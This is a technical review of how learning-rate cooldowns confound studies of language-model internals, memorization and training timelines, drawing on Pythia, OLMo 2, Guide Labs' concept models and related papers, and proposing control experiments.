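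That seems too strong, because two random directions in a space of 210 million dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the team chose the first axis because it led to a model with lower loss. The angle between each new gradient and the optimizer's running average of recent gradients is more informative. At the start of the cooldown, new gradients pointed slightly against the average, as they would if the weights were bouncing from side to side, but later they pointed slightly along it.

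### Which training text the model remembers

After training, Dremov and colleagues measured perplexity on each batch in the original order. The trunk checkpoint did best on the text it had been trained on most recently. This advantage ended abruptly at step 26,400, where unseen text began. For the cooled models, perplexity followed a U-shaped curve. It was lowest on batches from somewhat before the end of training and rose again for the last ones, because a learning rate near zero gives those batches almost no influence.

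Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trace such curves largely to the way AdamW combines updates. Weight decay shrinks the existing weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all past updates, in which step i has the coefficient

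cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

This example uses the 33,000-step run with a linear cooldown and a weight decay of 0.1, and assumes a peak learning rate of 10⁻³ for illustration. In the trunk checkpoint, the newest update counts most, and the update from step 13,200 counts 27% as much. In the cooled model, updates from the start of the cooldown count most. An update from halfway through the cooldown counts 64% as much, and one from 90% of the way through counts 14% as much. These coefficients alone put the low point too early, because old updates also lose their effect as the rest of the network changes. When Bergsma and colleagues corrected for this loss, their predicted curves closely matched the measured shapes in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

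In one experiment, the researchers cut the learning rate of a 610M model to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The loss on new batches kept falling after the cut, but the finished model did best on batches from before it. They then trained ten models, each with the same amount of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. That text helped most when it came before the cut, where the finished model's loss had been lowest. The falling loss was therefore a poor sign of how much the model was retaining from new text. This fits the idea that much of a cooldown's gain comes from removing noise.

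In one extreme case, the developers of Llama 3 405B tried a cooldown on training questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and saw no gain on its test questions. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this cooldown lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate already close to zero.

Earlier work had also linked forgetting to the learning rate schedule. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that image classifiers forgot examples much more slowly when the examples were seen just before a tenfold cut in the rate. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) studied Pythia, which used a cosine schedule, and found stronger immediate memorization early in training but more lasting memorization later. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) used a long constant phase followed by a linear decay over the last 50,000 of 300,000 steps, and the finished model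 no longer remembered test batches it had trained on before the decay.

If the 210M model trains on a passage at step 26,000, the trunk checkpoint 400 steps later probably still assigns that passage a higher probability than it otherwise would. If the learning rate stays high until step 33,000, later batches will overwrite much of that effect, but if the rate falls, more of it may survive. A researcher could call the passage memorized or forgotten depending on which checkpoint they test. The same problem affects attempts to find the training text behind a behaviour. In a trunk checkpoint, the influence of the newest batches may be about to fade, while in a released model the strongest influence may come from early in the cooldown, often just when the developers switched to their special data mix. Comparing the passage with similar unseen text at several intervals after the model trained on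 it would help with both problems.

The size of this problem in a big public model is less clear. Bergsma and colleagues found that the dip in the curve shrank as tokens per parameter increased, so the recency effect is probably larger in a run with 13 tokens per parameter than in one with thousands.

### What the layer probes can show

Every 1,000 steps of the cooldown, Dremov and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's hidden states to predict the next token. They initialized each probe as a copy of the model's readout at that step, trained it for 2,000 steps on about a million tokens, and tested it on held-out text. Perplexity fell at every layer as the cooldown went on, and the last layers improved most relative to their starting perplexity.

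The paper's appendix presents this as a sign that deeper layers refine their features more in the later stages of training. The closing section is more cautious and says "we did not arrive at useful conclusions" about what changes inside the model. The caution is right because several explanations fit the observation.

The result for the last layer is almost guaranteed. A probe there starts as the model's own readout, receives nearly the same hidden states, and has the same task, so its perplexity should drop when the model's does during the cooldown.

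At the other layers, part of the gain may come from the readout that each probe starts from. A probe has 768 × 50,304 weights, or about 39 million, and is trained on only a million tokens. An average vocabulary entry appears about 20 times in that sample, and most appear less often, so the probes probably still depend on their starting values when training stops. Because the readout becomes less noisy during the cooldown, probes for later checkpoints start from better values and could score better even if the hidden states had not changed.

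The hidden states could also have become less noisy, with the same information in the same directions. Or the model could have learned to compute something new. Only the last possibility would mean that trunk checkpoints lack features that the finished model has.

The most useful control would be to train a probe on the trunk checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the cooled model. If the probe improves, the improvement must come from the hidden states. If it gets worse while a new probe trained on the cooled model does better, the directions have probably shifted. Applying the cooled model's probe to the trunk would help to show whether the trunk already held the information in the form that the cooled model uses.

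A fixed probe still can't distinguish cleaner hidden states from new features written along existing directions. This needs a few more comparisons:

| Test | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Start probes on trunk hidden states from the cooled readout, and the reverse | Gains from the starting readout and gains from the hidden states |
| Train new probes on far more text until they stop improving | Information in the hidden states and the head start given to the probe |
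| Probe an average of nearby trunk checkpoints | Removal of noise and learning that needs the lower rate |
| Continue the trunk at the high rate for the same 6,600 steps | The lower rate and the extra text |

The long-training test works because a linear probe's loss is convex in its weights, so two probes with different starting weights reach the same loss if they train for long enough. The embedding layer is also a useful check. Its output depends only on the current token, so an improvement there cannot come from a new feature that uses context.

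*Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for a text's authorship on base models and applied them, without retraining, to the post-trained versions, including those of Apertus and OLMo 2. At positions within the text, the probes lost little accuracy on average. The same method would work for a trunk checkpoint and its branches, and would take very little compute for a model this small.

### Later comparisons of features and circuits

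A few later studies compare model internals before and after a cooldown, but all of them change something else at the same time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, changes the settings of the interpretable components along with the learning rate.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in eight checkpoints from the main training stage of OLMo-2-1B and in two that had gone through a cooldown. One task was indirect object identification. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". They measured how much the model needs a circuit as

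necessity = (accuracy without a random set of components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

For the largest circuits tested, necessity on this task was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then fell to 9–13% after the cooldowns.

This change may be a major reorganisation, but the cooldown data could also explain it. Each cooldown used about 51 billion tokens of specially chosen data, and accuracy on a multiple-choice copying task jumped from 38% to 98%, which Li and Subramani think likely reflects that data. The random comparison is also a concern in a model with only 272 components. If accuracy is normally 100%, and falls to 20% without the circuit and 80% without a random set of components, necessity is 60%. If the cooled model is more fragile, so that removing the random set leaves accuracy at only 30%, necessity drops to 10% although the circuit matters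 as much as before. Greater fragility is plausible here because cooled models are more sensitive to random noise in their weights. Running cooldowns on unchanged data and reporting accuracy separately for each kind of removal would settle whether the model reorganised.

Some evidence suggests that cooling also affects how a model responds to further training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints on the same data at a fixed learning rate and measured the angle between the main directions of the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The angle was about the same for all trunk checkpoints but rose sharply for those from the cooldown. Fine-tuning a trunk checkpoint may therefore understate how much the same fine-tuning would change the released model. SmolLM3's change of data could also have contributed to the rise.

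*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) has the most detailed record of individual neurons. OpenCoder-1.5B trained on about 2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, with a cooldown branch that ran from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most. About 16% of these neurons differed between two sets of test prompts at the same checkpoint, which gave a measure of the method's noise.

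The neurons in each set kept changing throughout the trunk. Late in training, about 30% of each set still changed over 20,000–30,000 steps, on top of the 16% from noise. Yet in the 16 cases where Wilam could test the model's predictions, the loss at positions where grammar decides the next token had mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training. Linear probes also recovered the grammar almost perfectly at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam tried them. A probe result from a trunk checkpoint may therefore hold for much longer than a list of the neurons involved. Random wandering in flat directions could produce some of the turnover in neurons, but it doesn't explain why the turnover kept slowing while the learning rate stayed constant.

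During the cooldown, turnover per step slowed for all 169 pieces of grammar. Smaller steps should slow turnover even if the model is not settling into anything, and the data mix changed at the same moment, so Wilam does not attribute the slowdown to the learning rate. The proposed remedy is to train one model twice on the same text, once at a constant rate and once with a decaying one. The 210M experiment came close to this design, but it did not include a run that continued the trunk at the high rate on the same text as the nine cooldowns.

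## Interpretability scores before and after cooldown in Guide Labs' concept models

The company Guide Labs trains language models with a built-in list of concepts, so researchers can score how interpretable a checkpoint is without fitting a probe or a dictionary afterwards. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's team scored a set of trunk checkpoints before and after giving each one its own cooldown. The cooldowns kept the same text collection, unlike most public cooldowns, but changed the settings of the concept component.

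### The concept module and its four scores

The models in this comparison are diffusion language models. During training, the program masks a random share of the tokens and the model fills them in, working in blocks of 64 tokens. Between the transformer and the readout sits the concept module, which splits each hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

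The known part is a sum of directions for 33,732 named and described concepts, each multiplied by the module's estimate of whether the concept is present. An annotation program labelled short chunks of the training text with these concepts, usually about 150 tokens each for web text. The unknown part works the same way, with 101,196 directions that the model learns on its own. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out. Because the readout is linear, each vocabulary token's score is exactly the sum of the scores from the three parts.

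Concept Loss measures how well the module detects the labelled concepts. The module gives a concept a probability p at each masked token, and the probability that it occurs somewhere in the chunk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens combine to give 0.64. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer (present or absent), averaged over all the known concepts. Most concepts are absent from any one chunk and easy to rule out, so the average is only about 0.002 in Steerling-8B, the company's largest model.

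Concept Contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual, ignoring signs. If the known concepts add 3 to the score, the unknown concepts subtract 2 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 5/6, or 83%.

Known Concept Alignment measures how well a concept's direction matches the concept's name and description. The team applies the readout to the direction to find the tokens it promotes most, and another language model rates their fit from 1 to 5. For a concept about academic publishers, "Wiley" and "ISBN" would fit well. Unlike the other three properties, this one has no training loss of its own.

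Concept Independence Loss measures overlap between the known and unknown parts. It is a scaled sum of the squared covariances between every number in one part and every number in the other. A value of zero means the two parts have no linear relationship.

### Before and after

The team trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, which spanned a 31-fold range. Every run followed a WSD schedule, spending 80% of training on the trunk at a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and then lowering the rate linearly to zero over the last 20%. The "before" and "after" scores therefore come from a trunk checkpoint and the cooldown branch that starts from it.

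| Metric | Change across the cooldown | Slope per tenfold compute, before and after | R² before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Loss | at most 0.02 | −0.000, −0.000 | 0.014, 0.648 |
| Concept Contribution | at most 0.02 | 0.057, 0.073 | 0.350, 0.536 |
| Known Concept Alignment | almost none | 0.447, 0.449 | 0.609, 0.645 |
| Concept Independence Loss | from 30–80 down to 5–20 | −17.4, −7.5 | 0.141, 0.801 |

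R² is the share of the variation between checkpoints explained by a trend against compute. The team concludes that three of the metrics are robust to the cooldown, while Concept Independence Loss falls by a factor of 3 to 10.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak for Concept Loss. A change of up to 0.02 is small for a score that runs from 0 to 1, but it is ten times the usual value of Concept Loss. The slopes look identical only because both round to zero at three decimal places. The pattern across checkpoints changed, though the average may not have. Compute accounted for about 1% of the variation on the trunk (R² = 0.014) and about 65% after the cooldown (R² = 0.648).

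Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four properties improve with compute, contrary to the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. That result comes from cooled models. With trunk checkpoints alone, the team would have seen no trend in Concept Loss and only a faint one in Concept Independence Loss.

It would be natural to credit the tighter fits to less noise in the weights, but R² also rises when a trend gets steeper. If the slopes and R² values come from the same straight-line fits, we can separate the two effects, because the scatter around the line is proportional to

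slope × √((1 − R²)/R²)

By this formula, the scatter in Concept Independence Loss fell by a factor of about eleven, far more than the slope did. Of the three metrics, it is also the most exposed to the other changes the team made. The scatter fell by only about 13% for Concept Contribution, whose gain in R² came mostly from the steeper slope, and by about 7% for Known Concept Alignment.

Guide Labs found that some of the remaining scatter came from how the compute budget was split between model size and training text. At the same compute budget, larger models did better on Concept Loss and Concept Independence Loss, while more training text improved Known Concept Alignment. Accounting for this split raised the R² values for cooled models from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94.

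### The settings that changed with the learning rate

The cooldown was also meant to prepare the module for ordinary use, when no concept labels are available. On the trunk, the module replaced its own estimates of the known concepts with the correct labels half the time. This is called teacher forcing, and it protects the rest of the model from bad early guesses. During the cooldown, the team lowered the share from 50% to zero. It also made the model rely fully on its own estimates for the unknown part. (The report's main text and its appendix define this last setting in opposite ways. The appendix's version fits the stated purpose.)

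The third change was to sparsity. A top-k limit keeps only the k strongest concepts at each token. The limit on known concepts rose from 16 on the trunk to 32 in the cooldown. For unknown concepts, the trunk had no listed limit, and the cooldown's limit was 128 out of 101,196.

The team itself links the drop in Concept Independence Loss to these changes, and the metric's definition gives a further reason to suspect them. The metric uses covariances, not correlations, so it depends on how large the two parts are as well as how closely they are related. With everything else fixed, the loss scales with the square of the unknown part's size, so it falls threefold if that part shrinks to 58% of its size and tenfold if it shrinks to 32%. Discarding all but 128 of the unknown part's concepts could plausibly shrink it that much. The residual would absorb whatever the limit removed, so neither the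 hidden state reaching the readout nor the model's predictions would change.

Concept Independence Loss can also change a lot at a constant learning rate. Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with no cooldown, and its Concept Independence Loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the run, then climbed to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to the decline in teacher forcing and a schedule that masked more and more of the text. If that is right, less teacher forcing raises the loss, so the end of teacher forcing probably didn't cause the drop in the smaller models. The main possible causes would then be the sparsity limit, the unknown part's other setting and the learning rate.

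Steerling-8B then went through a separate stage of 150 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell to zero. The limits of 32 and 128 applied there too, and teacher forcing of the known concepts again ended. Concept Independence Loss fell by only 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55. Concept Loss stayed at 0.002, Concept Contribution rose from 0.85 to 0.88, and Known Concept Alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77. The team also changed the data, the masking and the independence penalty, so this stage doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate any better. But it suggests that cooldown doesn't generally cause a 3- to 10-fold drop.

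The scores that held steady have the same problem, because two effects can cancel. The team argues that Known Concept Alignment doesn't depend on how the module mixes labels and estimates at inference, but the mixing during training does affect it. Of two 1.5B models trained at a constant learning rate, alignment reached about 3.7 in the one where teacher forcing stayed at 50% and stalled near 2.6 in the one where it fell to zero. Teacher forcing also fell to zero during the cooldown, yet alignment held steady. The cooldown may have been too short, or its steps too small, for the damage to appear, or the lower learning rate may have improved alignment enough to hide it.

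Separating these effects takes four runs from the same trunk checkpoint, all on the same text:

| | Module settings stay as on the trunk | Module settings change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate stays at its peak | Effect of the extra text | Extra text and settings |
| Learning rate falls to zero | Extra text and lower rate | All three, as in the team's cooldowns |

The top-left run controls for the cooldown's extra text, which adds 25% to the trunk's. The bottom-left run is most relevant to unannealed checkpoints in general. A first step that would take much less compute is to score the existing trunk checkpoints again with the limit of 128 switched on, since this requires no training. If most of the drop appears straight away, it has little to do with the learning rate.

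### The best model size for a given budget

The cooldown also changed an estimate that developers use to plan training runs. A fixed compute budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. For each budget, the team fitted a U-shaped curve of loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. It then fitted

best size = constant × computeᵃ

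On trunk checkpoints the exponent a was 0.574, so with ten times the compute the best model was about 3.7 times as large. For the exponent after the cooldown, the appendix's text gives 0.686 (a factor of 4.9), but the accompanying table lists 0.503 (a factor of 3.2), so one figure is above the trunk value and the other is below it. The table is probably wrong, because the text twice gives the size of the shift as 0.11, which matches 0.686, and also says that the best models were larger after cooling.

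A shift in either direction would mean that the cooldown helped some model sizes more than others. If the cooldown lowered every loss by the same proportion, as in the constant correction von Rütte and colleagues proposed, each curve would still be lowest at the same model size and the exponent would not change. The exponent relating loss to compute barely changed, from −0.073 to −0.072, so a developer could predict the loss trend correctly from trunk checkpoints and still choose the wrong model size.

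The evidence for the shift is weak, though. Each exponent is estimated from only four best sizes. For the team's plain diffusion models, which have no concept module, the 90% confidence interval after the cooldown is 0.541 to 0.707, which includes both 0.574 and 0.686. Comparing the same runs before and after should cancel some of this uncertainty, but probably not all.

If the shift is real, the module could again be responsible. It makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B, so new module settings could easily affect small models differently from large ones. The learning rate could also be the cause. Every model had the same peak rate, and if it was too high for the larger ones, the cooldown would have had more noise to remove from them. The plain models could help decide between these explanations, since they went through the same cooldown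 with no module settings to change. If their exponent also shifts, the module can't be the only cause.

### Models without a concept module

Three of the four metrics have no direct equivalent in an ordinary language model, which has no labelled concepts to detect and no division between known and unknown parts. A researcher could fit a sparse dictionary to an ordinary checkpoint and measure how much of each prediction it accounts for, much like Concept Contribution. But the checkpoint's weights would stay fixed while the dictionary was fitted, and the researcher could fit a new dictionary to each checkpoint. Guide Labs' module trains along with the network and has its own noise on the trunk. We therefore can't infer from stable Concept Contribution scores whether a dictionary would work equally well on a trunk checkpoint and its cooled version.

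Known Concept Alignment carries over best to ordinary models because it needs only a readout, which they already have, and a direction, which a probe or a dictionary can supply. The score and its trend were nearly the same before and after the cooldown, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who reads a direction's meaning from the tokens it promotes. However, concept labels guide Guide Labs' directions throughout training, while an ordinary model's features form without them. The score is also an average over a random sample of concepts, so individual directions could gain or lose meaning while the average stays the same.

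Researchers could test this directly on an ordinary model cooled down on unchanged data. They would take directions from a trunk checkpoint, list the 20 tokens each one promotes most under the trunk's readout, and do the same for those directions with a cooldown branch's readout. If the lists mostly match, noise in the trunk's readout has little effect on how people would interpret those directions. The comparison would take one matrix multiplication per checkpoint.

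## Developmental timelines from Pythia and OLMo 2

Researchers who study how language models develop rely heavily on two public checkpoint series, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo 2. Both use a cosine learning rate schedule, so a difference between an early and a late checkpoint could come from the extra training or from the lower rate.

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They all trained on the same text in the same order for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, with warmup over the first 1,430 steps. The OLMo 2 models have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The 1B model trained for about 1.9 million steps, or 4 trillion tokens, before a shorter stage on specially chosen text.

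The table below shows Pythia's schedule, calculated assuming the usual floor of a tenth of the peak learning rate. The last column is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far.

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | Summed learning rate, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1B | 36% (warmup) | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 4B | 100% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 40B | 96% | 24% |
| 50,000 | 100B | 76% | 58% |
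| 100,000 | 200B | 29% | 91% |
| 143,000 | 286B | 10% | 100% |

The learning rate falls by a factor of 7.6 between step 50,000, where *Latent Taxonomies* starts most of its Pythia runs, and the final checkpoint. It hardly changes between steps 2,000 and 20,000, while the amount of training grows tenfold. This stretch is nearly as good as a trunk, and a change within it can't be due to a falling rate.

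The overlap between training and schedule also affects studies that use the token count as an input. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much a model's loss rises when its smallest weights are deleted. The researchers chose Pythia because its model size and training stage vary separately, and they used the token count as one of the predictors for math and code. But their test checkpoints include steps 48,000 and 112,000, where the learning rate is about 78% and 20% of its peak, so the token term may partly reflect the schedule. Without refitting, the Pythia formula was wrong by 0.4 to 1.9 nats on OLMo 2, and a different relation between tokens and learning rate is one of several possible reasons. The published curves of the local learning coefficient on Pythia come from the same schedule.

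### Grammar features that appear after accuracy levels off

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to track how models learn subject-verb agreement. It studied three models of about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, the multilingual model BLOOM, and the original OLMo from 2024 (not OLMo 2). Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered two or three checkpoints. Its input was the middle layer's hidden states on 400 million tokens drawn from the model's training text or from similar text.

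To find the features that matter for agreement, the team estimated what would happen if each one were set to zero:

effect = change in (log probability of the wrong verb − log probability of the right verb)

They used gradients to approximate this effect, then divided its size at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints in the crosscoder to get that checkpoint's share. A feature for prepositions in Pythia has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so almost all of its effect is at the last checkpoint.

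Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% on agreement questions from BLiMP, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Accuracy then stayed level, but the model's features kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many important features detected word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion, some responded to whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people. Others, including one for nouns formed from verbs ("reactions", "performance"), were important mainly at 286 billion. The original OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period, up to 3 trillion tokens.

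Less noise could make late features look more important than they are. If the final model separates right from wrong verbs more sharply, every effect measured in log probability may grow. If all the effects doubled, a feature with the same role at two checkpoints would get shares of one third and two thirds. Doubling can't produce a share of 0.99, which requires one effect to be about a hundred times the others combined. General growth also can't easily explain a feature for multi-word nouns with shares of 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00, which mattered at 4 billion tokens and then stopped.

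Internal change after a plateau also doesn't require a falling learning rate. On OpenCoder's trunk, the grammar neurons that Wilam tracked kept changing long after the loss on grammar had levelled off. The Pythia result doesn't show precisely when "late" features formed. The crosscoder has no checkpoint between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so a late feature could have formed at 20 billion, when the learning rate was still near its peak, or at 250 billion. Adding a checkpoint at step 20,000 would separate some of these cases.

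The multilingual result is more sensitive to noise. For each language, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features with the largest effects on number agreement, then counted how many the languages shared. The overlap was considerably higher at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages in Latin script, although accuracy was similar. Random errors change which features appear near the bottom of each list, so even two languages that use exactly the same features will have different lists, and the lists will overlap more when there is less noise. If BLOOM's learning rate also fell between these checkpoints, the reduced noise could explain some of the increase in overlap.

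Two observations suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. The overlap for several languages dipped between 6 and 55 billion tokens before rising, and steadily fading noise would not produce a dip. The team also read the texts that activated each feature, and found early features tied to one language and later ones that worked across several. The team acknowledges that these readings involve judgment. Repeating the top-ten comparison at several neighbouring checkpoints would show how much the lists change by chance.

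### Three phases in the geometry of hidden states

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's hidden states occupy. They collected the last layer's hidden state at the final token of many texts and computed the variance along each principal direction. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective number of directions is

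RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

In both Pythia and OLMo 2, this number went through three phases: it collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- or threefold, then shrank again. The team calls the last two phases entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. In Pythia, the match between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text peaked towards the end of the entropy-seeking phase. Most of the gain on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the compression-seeking phase.

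Fading noise could look like compression, because RankMe is very sensitive to small amounts of variance spread over many directions. Suppose ten directions share 95% of the variance equally, and noise in the weights spreads the other 5% evenly over 1,000 more. If the noise shrinks to 1% of the variance, RankMe falls from 15.4 to 11.1, with no change in the ten real directions. A falling learning rate could therefore produce a drop of this kind without any reorganization in the model.

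The best evidence for a different cause comes from a small theoretical model, a linear network trained by gradient descent, in which Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases. Compression appeared only when some output classes were more frequent than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Both conditions hold in language models. It disappeared when the team replaced the usual loss with squared error. So the loss and the data can cause compression, but results from a linear network don't establish how much of the compression in Pythia they cause.

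Late in its training, OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression. The learning rate falls steadily along a cosine curve, so fading noise alone should not make the hidden states expand again. The directions with little variance also carry real information, so a change in them is not necessarily a change in noise. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B cut accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left it at 85%.

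The TriviaQA result is harder to judge because other models have improved on factual questions as their learning rate fell, and compression overlaps in time with the lower rate. The score rose suddenly under a smooth schedule, which suggests a change in the model. But gradual improvement can also look sudden on a test that credits only correct answers. The team describes its findings as primarily correlational.

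The learning rate schedule is a strong rival explanation for the same paper's claim about fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had lower loss on those conversations but higher loss on a different set of instructions. In a related test, the win rate of models tuned on the conversations against models tuned on the other set fell from 14% to 9%. Li and colleagues attribute this growing sensitivity to "overtrained" base models.

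In Apertus and SmolLM3, sensitivity to random changes in the weights rose only once the learning rate fell. If OLMo 2 behaves the same way, the lower rate may be responsible for much of what looks like an effect of long training. Applying the same fine-tuning to several checkpoints from the constant-rate part of one training run would distinguish the effect of longer training from that of the lower rate.

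### When the readout learns to express what the model has encoded

Learning-rate settings can also change the timing of developments at the very start of training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the readout develops. A model might encode that "keys" is plural before its readout can use that information to prefer "are" over "is", and a test of its answers would then miss what it had learned.

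The team fitted one sparse dictionary to the readout rows of every vocabulary token at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the weights and no text. Across three Pythia sizes, the readout reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. Of 21 dictionaries, 20 gave the same window. In OLMo 2 7B, the strongest change came 1–3% of the way through the main stage, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

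A second analysis used linear probes, instead of a dictionary, to recognize 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's readout. Median accuracy started at chance and ended at 87%, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000.

On simple agreement questions, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states was nearly perfect by step 512, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The best readout taken from any other intermediate checkpoint also performed at chance. On ordinary text, however, applying Pythia-1B's step-1,000 readout to earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and by 0.15 nats at step 512.

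Whether a later readout seems to reveal more information in an earlier checkpoint can depend on how the two readouts' directions are oriented. Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy at step 1,000 rose from 80% to 92.5% when the final readout replaced the checkpoint's own. Rotating the final readout to align as closely as possible with the step-1,000 readout before using it lowered accuracy to 56.6%. Anyone who applies a cooled model's readout to a trunk checkpoint should report the result with and without such a rotation.

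To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained 31M-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three runs had the same starting weights and differed only in the readout's learning rate. A fourth used the normal rate and a warmup half as long.

| Readout learning rate | Typical step at which readout features peaked | Step by which outputs caught up with the probe |
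|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4 × normal | 32 | 1,024 |

The ability in the last column is predicting how frequent the next token is. Early in training, the gap between probe and outputs was larger in runs where the readout learned more slowly, even where the table shows the gap closing at the same step. Halving the warmup left the typical feature peak unchanged. At 0.27 billion tokens, the run with the fastest readout had a loss 2.08 nats lower than the run with the slowest, but by the end all runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

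These runs show that a learning-rate setting can change when a development occurs in training while barely affecting the finished model. They don't test a cooldown, because they changed the learning rate from the start of training and in only one matrix. The evidence is also limited, because there was one run per setting and the readout holds about 42% of the model's parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

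The readout's reorganization also affects how the grammar timeline should be interpreted. Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens correspond to steps 512 and 2,000, at the start of the reorganization and just after it. They measured each feature's effect through the model's output probabilities, so some features that seem to gain or lose importance between those checkpoints may have changed very little in the middle layer, while the readout changed how their information reached the answer.

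### Continuing every checkpoint at the same rate

The fixed-rate control in *Latent Taxonomies* was part of a study of whether models generalize along categories. People who hear that robins have a certain bone will think sparrows are more likely to have it than whales are. The researchers invented eight creatures with made-up names, arranged them in a family tree, and mixed sentences about their properties into the models' normal training text for 5,000 steps. They then compared the probability the models gave to a creature sharing a new property with its closest relative and the probability they gave to it having a property that only more distant creatures had.

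Older checkpoints of both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B generalized more strongly along the tree, with a few exceptions. Every Pythia run in this comparison used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and every OLMo run used 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The control gives every checkpoint the same learning rate during the test, but the starting weights still reflect the learning rates used earlier. Noise in steep directions should soon settle at a common level, while flat directions may stay different throughout the 5,000 steps. The test batches for Pythia held 65,000 tokens instead of the original 2 million, so gradient noise was much larger for every checkpoint and probably outweighed any initial difference.

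The study's comparison of model sizes has no such control. Each model kept the learning rate of its original run, so the finding that larger models generalize less could be partly due to differences in learning rate. The researchers instead suggest that larger models memorize individual facts faster and so gain less from using categories.

Researchers could adapt the fixed-rate method to internal measurements. They would train every checkpoint a little further at the same learning rate on its normal data, then fit probes or a crosscoder to the results. This would give the checkpoints similar levels of noise without cooling any of them. However, a late checkpoint would have to return to a much higher rate than it ended with. Raising the rate again made Apertus's loss on text rise slowly, so some late abilities might weaken before researchers measure them.

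### Plotting against the summed learning rate

Another control changes only the horizontal axis of the plot, replacing the step count with the sum of the learning rates so far, written τ. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. A step at a tenth of the peak rate moves the weights less than a step at the peak, so counting steps overstates how much training happens late in a cosine run. In Pythia, the last 43,000 steps are 30% of the run but add only about 9% of τ.

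The paper predicts how loss should fall with τ from a small model of the readout. Let β be the spread of the model's scores. To assign a probability close to 1 to one token, the model needs a large β. While β is large but still well short of its target, the loss above its minimum is proportional to 1/β, and the gradient that pushes β upwards is proportional to 1/β². Since β then grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², β³ grows in proportion to τ, and

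loss above the minimum ∝ 1/τ^(1/3)

Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia checkpoints by fitting a power of τ plus a constant for each model size. After the earliest part of training, the exponents were close to one third, and subtracting the constants made the curves for different sizes coincide. The exponents for OLMo models were similar.

What counts as a slowdown depends on whether training is measured in steps or in τ. From step 50,000 to step 143,000, the number of steps grows 2.9-fold but τ grows only 1.7-fold. If the one-third law is applied to τ, the loss above the minimum should fall by about 17%. Someone who applied the law to steps would expect a 30% fall, see a smaller one, and might conclude that the model had begun to run out of capacity.

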